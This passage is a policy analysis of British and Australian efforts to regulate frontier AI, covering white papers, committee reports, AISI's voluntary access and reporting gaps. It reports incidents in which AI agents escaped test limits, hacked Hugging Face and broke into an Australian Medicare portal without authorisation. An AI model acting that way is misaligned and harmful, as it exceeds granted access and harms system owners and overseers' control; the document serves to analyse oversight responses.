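Sunak gave more weight to the most serious risks of AI than the white paper had. In a speech in October 2023, shortly before he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he said that companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand, and promised not to rush. In the meantime, he set up the AI Safety Institute, whose tests would improve the government's understanding.

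The UK government went further in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. It accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, and made a case for future binding requirements on the small number of organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose models. By February 2024, the Conservatives accepted that frontier developers might need a law of their own and disputed only its timing.

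The response set several conditions for legislation. Understanding of the risks had to have "matured", and ministers had to know which measures would reduce them. Countries would want binding measures if AI's abilities kept growing exponentially and voluntary measures fell short of the risk. Above all, the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

None of these conditions came with a date or a measurable test. Ministers did not say how they would recognise a mature understanding of risk, or how many broken promises would show that voluntary measures had failed. That left the government to judge for itself whether the conditions had been met. The response also had no review clause and named no event that would trigger legislation. Ministers could have promised, for example, to introduce a bill if a leading developer released a model without giving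 the institute access.

The first condition is also hard to meet for frontier AI, because companies release a new generation of models before researchers understand the previous one. A government that waits until it understands the frontier may wait indefinitely.

Ministers worried that a premature law might impose the wrong measures, lose some of the benefits of AI and leave the country unable to adapt. Schuett and colleagues are similarly uncertain about the right rules, but they recommend a broad statutory duty at once. In the 2024 response, ministers did not fully explain why uncertainty about the right rules should also delay a principle. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned at the time that delay would leave harms unaddressed, let other countries set the terms and deny businesses certainty.

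### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Labour had attacked Sunak for moving too slowly. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley summit in November 2023 by calling for binding requirements on developers and mocking the prime minister as an "inaction man". The party's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

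Labour won, and Kyle became technology secretary. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, ministers said they would establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models. But ministers did not fully commit to a bill in that session of Parliament, as Ritchie and colleagues recount.

Kyle's tone had also changed. He now pointed out that some technology companies were spending more on innovation than the whole British state, and said ministers should treat them with "a sense of humility" and the statecraft normally used with other countries. He wanted law agile enough to give new products a "soft landing". In October 2024 the government opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals for new technology.

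Keir Starmer, the prime minister, gave the clearest reason for waiting in January 2025, when he introduced a plan to expand the use of AI and wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". In the same month the government replaced the head of the Competition and Markets Authority because it judged the regulator's plans to promote growth insufficient. A policy of relying on existing regulators depends on ministers letting them be strict, and the replacement is uncomfortably similar to the political pressure on the FSA before 2008 that Lord Turner described.

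Labour had strong reasons to want the growth. It had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7, and its own commitments limited how far it could raise taxes or borrow. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had predicted that AI could save the public sector up to £40 billion a year.

In the first half of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly voted to amend a data bill so that AI companies would have to obey British copyright law when they train models sold in Britain. The Commons rejected the amendment each time, and the Lords eventually gave way so that the bill could pass. Observers then expected the government to widen its promised AI bill into a "comprehensive" one that also dealt with copyright. The manifesto had promised duties for a handful of companies, and the main parties were not far apart on those. A bill that also had to settle a dispute between technology companies and the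 creative industries would be much harder to write.

Critics attributed ministers' hesitation to economic worries rather than simple caution. The academics Jirotka and Grieman (2025), writing in the *New Statesman* in June 2025, thought it came from "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". Ritchie and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle's remarks about humility fit that explanation rather well.

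No draft bill had appeared when TechRepublic published *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, a report on a campaign for binding rules. Officials were by then saying that existing law already regulated AI and that they had to avoid hindering innovation, a position close to that of the Conservatives in 2023. Campaigners blamed American resistance to strong AI rules. Jonathan Berry, who had been Sunak's AI minister, was among those asking for explicit regulation of systems that pose existential risks.

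Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the new government was disbanding the technology department, which had produced the white paper and the 2024 response, and that peers had demanded an explanation. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered across government.

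Starmer therefore left office after two years in which his government had neither passed a frontier AI law nor acquired the power to compel the testing on which its policy relied. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law.

### A 2025 proposal for a frontier regulator

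In July 2025, a year after the King's Speech, Ritchie and colleagues set out what the missing law might contain. Parliament would create an independent regulator for frontier developers and give it broad principles to enforce. The proposal applies the argument of the chapter by Schuett and colleagues to Britain, and Anderljung worked on both.

The law would cover models mainly based on the computation used to train them. One option is a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. Another is a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the computation used to train the largest model. If the largest model had used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the law would cover every model above 5 × 10²⁵.

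A moving threshold would spare smaller companies as training gets cheaper, but a model whose abilities had not changed could drop out of regulation because a competitor had trained a much bigger one. Some newer models also perform better by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations does not include. Ritchie and colleagues expect that the regulator would have to add other measures, such as the number of users, the training data or dangerous abilities.

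Companies above the threshold would have three duties:

1. They must not impose intolerable risks on society when they develop or deploy a model.
2. They must take measures to prevent anyone from stealing it.
3. They must give relevant information to the regulator, to businesses that build on the model, and to its users.

The safety duty covers development as well as release, so it would apply to a dangerous model that a company used only internally. The term "intolerable" is very broad. A regulator could challenge the limits that companies set for themselves under the Seoul commitments, but the proposal does not specify what the right limits are.

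The regulator would need expert staff and the power to supervise companies and take enforcement action. It would also need enough freedom to update its detailed requirements as the technology changed. The proposal does not set fines or specify whether the regulator could stop a release.

The AI Security Institute would probably stay separate from the regulator. Some people wanted to turn it into the regulator, since it already had the expertise. Others feared that companies would cooperate less with a body that could punish them, and Ritchie and colleagues thought this fear would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. They compared the institute to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on security without regulating it. The separation could be hard to maintain, because the regulator would want the institute's findings,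 and a developer that expected the institute to share them would have the same reason to hold back.

Besides developers' greater knowledge of their models, Ritchie and colleagues give two reasons for regulating developers as well as users. First, many businesses may come to depend on a few models, so one fault could do damage across the economy, as a failure at a large bank can. Second, other industries already combine the two kinds of regulation. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly.

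They also thought it unwise to wait, because they expected AI to advance at least as much by the time Parliament passed a bill as it had between GPT-4 (2023) and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (2025). This supports starting early and writing the duties broadly.

The objection they take most seriously is that Britain is a fairly small market. If British law required something that companies did not already do elsewhere, some might withdraw their models, and British users would lose the benefits while the global risk stayed much the same. The proposal therefore stays close to the Seoul commitments and to what the EU requires of the most powerful models. That should keep the extra cost low, but it also limits how much the law could add. The law would mainly give a British authority the right to demand information and enforce promises that most leading companies had already made.

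## The United Kingdom in autumn 2026: the dispute over a frontier AI law

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

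By early October there were reports of further incidents, in which agents built by American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

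Two parliamentary committees asked for less drastic laws. By the end of November the prime minister agreed with much of what they had written about the danger, but on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing.

### What AISI gets by agreement

AISI tests models before release because developers let it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. In another evaluation, two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

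But AISI depends on companies' agreement, so it can't compel them to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last matters most when the potential harm is greatest, for example if AISI concluded that a model gave real help with a biological weapon and the developer thought its safeguards were adequate.

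In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, and note that only legislation could give it the power to compel access.

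Such a power would help more when a company is reluctant than when the White House is, because Parliament can't give orders to the US government. A British legal duty would still give an American company a reason to refuse an informal request from Washington, since complying would mean breaking the law in a country where it does business. If the request became an American legal order, the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain.

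### Ten gaps and a duty to prevent harm

The business committee began its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

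The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Most concern companies based abroad, so the last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how far a British law could reach them. The committee did not make this estimate.

| Gap | What Britain lacks | Reach of a British law over a developer based abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and acceptable risk | Official definitions of the harms to prevent and the level of risk to accept | Britain can define these for itself |
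| Model access | A legal power to obtain access to models | Access could be a condition of selling in Britain |
| Verification | Independent checks on companies' safety claims | Checks could be a condition of sale |
| Internal use, training and containment | Adequate controls on a model before its release | Weak if the work happens abroad |
| Safety evidence | A requirement to show evidence before release | Evidence could be a condition of sale |
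| Incident reporting | A duty to report incidents | Strong for incidents in Britain, weaker for others |
| Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt deployment | Strong over services sold in Britain, none over use elsewhere |
| Irreversible release | Sufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | Weak, because people can download the model from abroad |
| Liability and redress | Adequate ways for victims to obtain a remedy | Fairly strong for harm in Britain, though collecting damages abroad may be slow |
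| Whistleblowers | Sufficient protection for staff who report dangers | Strong only for staff who work in Britain |

Irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models on their own computers. The developers can't later withdraw the copies. The committee noted that Chinese developers were releasing more of these models, which are cheap and easy to adopt, and that the models could spread widely through the British economy.

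To close the gaps, the committee suggested that Britain may need five approaches at once:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights that gives people protections and remedies
- criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The committee called these approaches "interlocking" because each has limits on its own. A law aimed at known risks may miss an unforeseen danger, which a general duty might cover. Criminal law can punish someone who uses a model to plan an attack but does little to make the developer improve its safeguards. The committee therefore asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

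The duty to prevent harm is a principle, so its effect would depend heavily on the wording. Suppose, for illustration, that people in Britain have 50 million conversations a day with a model and that one in ten million contributes to a serious harm, or five a day. If the duty were absolute, the developer would break the law every day, however careful it was. Under a duty like the one in the 1974 health and safety law, the developer would have to show that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, and an inspector could ask why it had not adopted a safeguard that its competitors used.

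Parliament would therefore need to decide what level of risk is acceptable, or tell a regulator to decide, before developers could know what the duty required. The committee listed the missing definitions first and argued that such decisions belong to a government accountable to Parliament. At present companies choose their own limits, so even if they choose well, they are making decisions about public safety that voters cannot reverse.

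AISI is not a regulator, as the committee noted, so Parliament would also have to decide who would enforce the duty. Ritchie and colleagues had expected a regulator to be separate from AISI, partly to keep companies cooperating with AISI. But separation may not be enough. *The Guardian*, as cited by Constantin, reported that officials fear creating a new regulator could itself cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

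Ministers have often treated regulation as harmful to growth. The committee argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. It used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure doesn't measure how much a testing law would speed up adoption, and people may use a chatbot every day without knowing whether anyone has tested it.

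### The wider bill that the human rights committee wants

On 14 September, two months before the business committee reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that began in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Sobel, who proposed the superintelligence ban, chairs the joint committee.

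Its report is mostly about harms that AI already causes or could soon cause. Witnesses described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that affects Black and minority ethnic people most, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions for organisations that damage people's rights. The new regulator would be a single independent body with statutory powers, and the law would impose duties of transparency and due diligence, as Business Quarter reported in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

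The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. Critics had predicted something similar when the 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators. The committee also objected to large developers passing legal liability to the businesses that use their models. Those businesses are often less powerful and less able to find or prevent faults. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which for a fault in a general-purpose model will usually be its developer.

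The human rights committee's bill would be much wider than the law Labour promised in 2024. It would have to settle when the police may scan faces in public as well as set duties for a handful of frontier developers, which a minister could draft separately. A wide bill would help more people sooner, because most people encounter AI at work or in public services. It would also attract more opponents and take longer to pass, as ministers found when copyright became part of the argument in 2025.

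Neither committee can make the government legislate, and ministers can reject every recommendation in both reports. They have two months to respond to the human rights report, and by the same convention their reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027.

### AISI's letter and the prime minister's four principles

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published their letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

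According to the letter, AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could advance beyond people's ability to oversee and control it.

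The letter is advice from a public body to the prime minister and places no duty on anyone. It is still significant because AISI has tested the models and talks to the companies regularly. The government had often given scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay a law. AISI's directors were just as uncertain, but they warned that waiting was also dangerous.

Burnham responded with four principles, which he described as the start of a conversation about global guardrails:

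- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

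Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. The written version, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), omits that suggestion and does not specify what would happen if a company refused to admit the experts.

The principles were an opening position for negotiations. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Burnham wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked companies to be transparent and to use AISI's testing.

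Byrne immediately challenged Burnham on the transparency principle. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept the principles. Burnham answered that some people in the laboratories were worried about the pace and thought intervention was needed. He may well be right, but a company can want governments to intervene and still prefer to control how much of a report the public sees.

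The announcement did include one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to meet tougher security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Burnham said a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions showed the need for better defences. Investigations were continuing, but he said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The bill would require a hospital to report a serious AI-enabled attack, but nothing in Burnham's announcement would require the AI's developer to report that its model had escaped a test.

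### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, published ten more principles. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the foundation developed the principles with participants in confidential talks.

The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress but call for caution with frontier AI. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment, and humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest. They also cover fulfilling work, access to education and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens (Constantin, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026), and developers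 must address "potential existential risks".

Accounts differ on the companies' role. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signatories, and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), calls people from those companies contributors and participants. It also disclaims any aim "to prescribe a regulatory system".

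At most, the companies made a rather loose voluntary commitment. The Seoul commitments of 2024 at least required each company to publish a policy on severe risks, which outsiders could read and grade. It would be hard to grade a company on whether it had served humanity and the environment. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now had to put them into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

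By early December, Britain had a warning from AISI, four principles from the prime minister and ten from the King's summit, but none of them imposed a new legal duty on developers. The G20 could give the prime minister's four principles legal force by turning them into a treaty. But treaties do not change British law by themselves, so Parliament would normally have to pass an Act before the treaty bound companies in Britain.

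### Would a law cost Britain the newest models?

Reynolds explained the government's position to the BBC on 6 December. It was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, he said, in remarks reported by Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. His argument has five premises:

1. The most advanced models come first from the United States and, after a delay, from China.
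2. Britain would be worse off without access to them.
3. A legal duty to have models independently tested before release could cost Britain that access.
4. The loss would do more harm than the duty would prevent.
5. No country can deal with the problem by passing a law on its own.

If all five are true, Britain should rely on voluntary testing while it seeks an international agreement.

The business committee accepts that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company, is a partial exception. But a government can regulate products made abroad if they are sold in its country. Foreign carmakers, for example, must meet British safety standards to sell cars in Britain. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can likewise set the terms for AI sold in Britain.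 Reynolds's comment that rules are no use with nobody to regulate would apply only if the developers stopped selling there.

Nobody in the dispute seriously denies that Britain benefits from access to frontier models. Businesses and the public use the models after release, and AISI tests them beforehand. If the public lost access, the harm would be mainly economic, whereas if AISI lost it, the government would know less about models that foreign companies, and possibly foreign attackers, were already using. A law could affect one kind of access without the other. For example, a developer that disliked a new regulator might stop giving AISI early access but still sell its models to British customers.

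The argument depends most on the claim that a testing duty would drive developers away. Reynolds presented this as a risk, saying the challenge would be "if" Britain took a legal step and lost access as a result. There is some evidence that companies withhold products over regulation. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 after the data protection authority intervened, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

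These were disputes about particular products, and the Italian one was short. Laws aimed at frontier developers have not caused a general withdrawal. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California and kept releasing models after the state's law took effect in January 2026. Most of the leading developers signed the EU's code, although Meta refused. In September 2026 OpenAI supported binding British requirements for the few organisations that develop the most capable models, as Business Quarter reported. A company may favour regulation in general and still dislike the resulting bill, but a developer that planned to leave because of a bill would not normally support binding requirements.

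Britain has less bargaining power than these examples might suggest. The EU has more than six times as many people, and a Californian company can't avoid Californian law by closing a sales office. The White House's request in September suggests that it may also be a greater threat to access than the companies are. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, and not having one did not protect the institute's access. Ministers would therefore need to show that a law would make another interruption more likely, which is plausible but unproven.

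The effect on developers also depends on what the law requires. If a developer already gives AISI early access, a duty to continue adds little work, though it removes the freedom to stop. A duty to report incidents to Britain would also add little work for a company that already sends similar reports to California or Brussels. But a licence that let a British regulator delay every release for months would give developers a strong reason to launch elsewhere first. Reynolds's concern applies more strongly to such a licence, or to Sobel's ban, than to a reporting duty.

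Whether the loss would outweigh the benefit depends on how likely Britain would be to lose access and for how long. If a year without the newest models cost Britain the full £38 billion that the committee gives as AI's largest likely annual gain, a law would need a yearly safety benefit of roughly £38 billion multiplied by the chance of losing access to be worth passing. The £38 billion is probably far too high, because businesses could still use older or open-weight models.

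| Chance that the law costs Britain access | Benefit needed if the loss lasts a year | Benefit needed if it lasts a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £380 million | about £32 million |
| 5% | £1.9 billion | about £160 million |
| 20% | £7.6 billion | about £630 million |

The calculation leaves out what Britain would lose if AISI could no longer test models early, which is hard to express in pounds. A minister who expects a 20% chance of a year-long loss would get a result about 240 times as large as a critic who expects a 1% chance of a month-long one, so the two could agree about everything else and still reach opposite conclusions. The government has not published an estimate of either the probability or the length of a loss.

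Reynolds's last premise is that "This is not something any one country could pass a law for" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). This is true if the goal is to stop dangerous AI everywhere. British law could not prevent a company in California from training a dangerous model and using it internally, or a company in China from publishing the weights of one. The committee agrees, so it wants an international convention as well as a domestic law, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention during its G20 presidency.

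A country can reduce harm within its borders without controlling what happens elsewhere. Most of the gaps the committee identified concern things that Parliament could require of companies that sell in Britain. California passed its law alone, and anyone in the world can now read the safety frameworks it requires developers to publish. If every government waited for the others, there would be no laws for an international agreement to build on. In the same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds could accept testing as a norm because he objected to making it a legal duty, and the two differ only when a company declines to be tested.

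### What would make the government decide

The government has not ruled out a future law. In September a spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" and that any new measures would be based on evidence and aimed at identified risks. Narayan wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Neither the spokesperson nor Narayan gave a date or said what evidence would be enough.

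Narayan was less open to the idea at the Labour conference. He said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, but no law forbids the training itself. Copyright law would also do little about a model trained in California. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the claim about training from its English lawsuit against Stability AI because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

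Like its Conservative predecessor, the government has set neither a date nor a test for deciding whether to legislate. Ministers could, for example, have promised a bill if AISI lost access to a leading developer's models for more than two weeks, in which case the 17-day interruption that began in September would have triggered one. They could also have promised to decide by a fixed date if the G20 had not reached an agreement. Burnham hopes that world leaders will approve the compact in Manchester in November 2027, but he has not said what Britain will do if they don't.

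## Australia: from voluntary guidance to planned legislation

Australia's government has promised a statute on frontier AI, which Britain's government has so far declined to do. In 2024 it proposed binding rules for AI, but it later dropped them and relied on existing laws. On 10 November 2026 it announced plans for six duties for developers and a regulator to enforce them. By early December it had not introduced a bill.

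### The ten guardrails of 2024

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, led the first attempt. On 5 September 2024 his department published a consultation paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Organisations that built or used high-risk AI would have had to meet ten requirements:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, including a plan for complying with the law.
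2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Secure AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use.
5. Make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene.
6. Tell people when AI makes a decision about them, talks to them or generates what they see.
7. Let people affected by a system challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
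9. Keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the guardrails.

Most of the mandatory guardrails proposed in Australia's 2024 paper were principles, because the paper did not say how much testing or oversight was enough. It proposed treating highly capable general-purpose models as high-risk because nobody could foresee all their uses. A frontier developer would therefore have had to test its models even if it did not know which Australian hospitals or banks would use them.

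The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding:

- **Amend existing laws one by one.** Parliament would add the guardrails to the laws that already govern particular fields, such as medical devices.
- **Pass a framework statute.** A new law would define the guardrails and high-risk AI, and Parliament would amend other laws so that existing regulators could enforce them.
- **Pass an AI Act.** A single law would impose the guardrails across the whole economy, possibly with a new regulator.

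The choice mattered most for frontier developers, because the first two options would have left enforcement to regulators whose powers mostly cover the businesses that use AI. Critics found the same gap in Britain's 2023 white paper. An AI Act could have covered developers directly.

On the same day, the government published almost the same list as a voluntary standard so that companies could start early. This standard lasted longer than the proposed mandatory rules. Husic lost his post in a reshuffle in May 2025, and the proposal "evaporated" under his successor, Tim Ayres, according to *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026). Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the proposal came from two and a half years of consultation, which had found existing laws inadequate for the risks of AI.

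### The National AI Plan of December 2025

The government took the opposite view of existing laws in its National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, describes the country's laws as strong and "largely technology-neutral", meaning they apply to a harmful act whether or not someone used AI to commit it. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields and report any gaps. Businesses would get voluntary guidance, which by then had shrunk from ten guardrails to six recommended practices.

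The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to test new models and advise ministers and regulators. Fraser thinks its budget of A$29.9 million over four years is too small for the work. The institute would study "upstream" risks, which come from how companies build and train models, and "downstream" harms to the people who use them. But the government gave it no power to obtain a model from a developer.

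A Treasury review in October 2025 had provided some evidence for relying on existing law. It found that consumers had the same protections when they bought AI products as when they bought anything else. That finding is much less relevant to a model still being tested, because the model has no customers and no Australian regulator supervises the laboratory.

Ministers promised they would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. Like British ministers, they set no date for deciding and named no event that would make them act. In February 2026 they scrapped an expert body on AI that they had spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up.

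### The July 2026 announcement

Seven months after the plan, Anthony Albanese, the Labor prime minister, changed course. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, he promised to legislate national AI standards and set up an Office of AI in his own department. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he said it was "only natural" that the government had so far dealt with AI issue by issue, but it now wanted a national approach. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the university, was not surprised, since "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot".

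The standards were mainly about data centres and copyright. *AI in Australia's interests*, a press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised that large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. It also promised that artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. The release mentioned safety requirements in passing but included no duty to test frontier models or report incidents, and no safety regulator.

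A week later Ayres, Leigh and Charlton published a separate list of AI safety priorities, including a "digital duty of care" for online services, privacy reform, safety at work and rules for automated decisions in government. Fraser says most of these are old policies that ministers had neglected for months or years, though he thinks a general duty of care could be useful because it might cover harms that nobody has listed in advance.

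### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system. The government did not know, and as far as OpenAI's records show, neither did the company.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health research agency, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It gained unauthorised access and retrieved public and non-public data, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in Parliament.

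The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that when Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, he said nobody believed personal information had been accessed "at this stage". OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

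The delay caused more anger than the intrusion. OpenAI took almost three months to tell anyone in Australia, and then it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) noted that staff checked that inbox only once a day. They saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived.

| Stage | Length | What might have shortened it |
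|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion on 19 June until OpenAI recorded it internally, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents while they ran |
| From that record until the email of 10 September | At least 29 days | An early report with incomplete facts |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learned of it | 9 days | A named contact in government, and faster escalation by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |

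Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that it was better to report early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

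Australia had no law specifically requiring an AI developer to report that its model had broken into someone else's system. The main reporting duties fell on the organisation attacked. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents, and under privacy law an organisation that loses personal information must tell the people affected if serious harm is likely. These duties do little good when the victim is unaware of the attack, as Services Australia was.

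A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Assuming OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, a five-day deadline would have meant that the government heard by 17 August, 24 days sooner than it did. With a 15-day deadline, it would have heard two weeks sooner. Neither deadline would have shortened the period before OpenAI noticed the incident, which was probably the longest of the three. Only better monitoring, or controls that stopped the agent in the first place, could have done that.

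### A review in seven weeks

The government ordered a "rapid review" on the day it disclosed the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, known as PM&C, led it with the national cyber coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on five subjects:

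- requirements to report AI-related cyber incidents, including thresholds and where to send reports
- how government agencies share information and escalate an incident
- what AI companies must tell the government, and how they should cooperate
- whether existing offences, penalties and regulators deter such incidents
- how to protect government systems against AI

The terms of reference set no deadline, but the government released the recommendations on 10 November, 47 days later. This speed made the review less independent, because Services Australia and the Signals Directorate helped to review a response they had taken part in.

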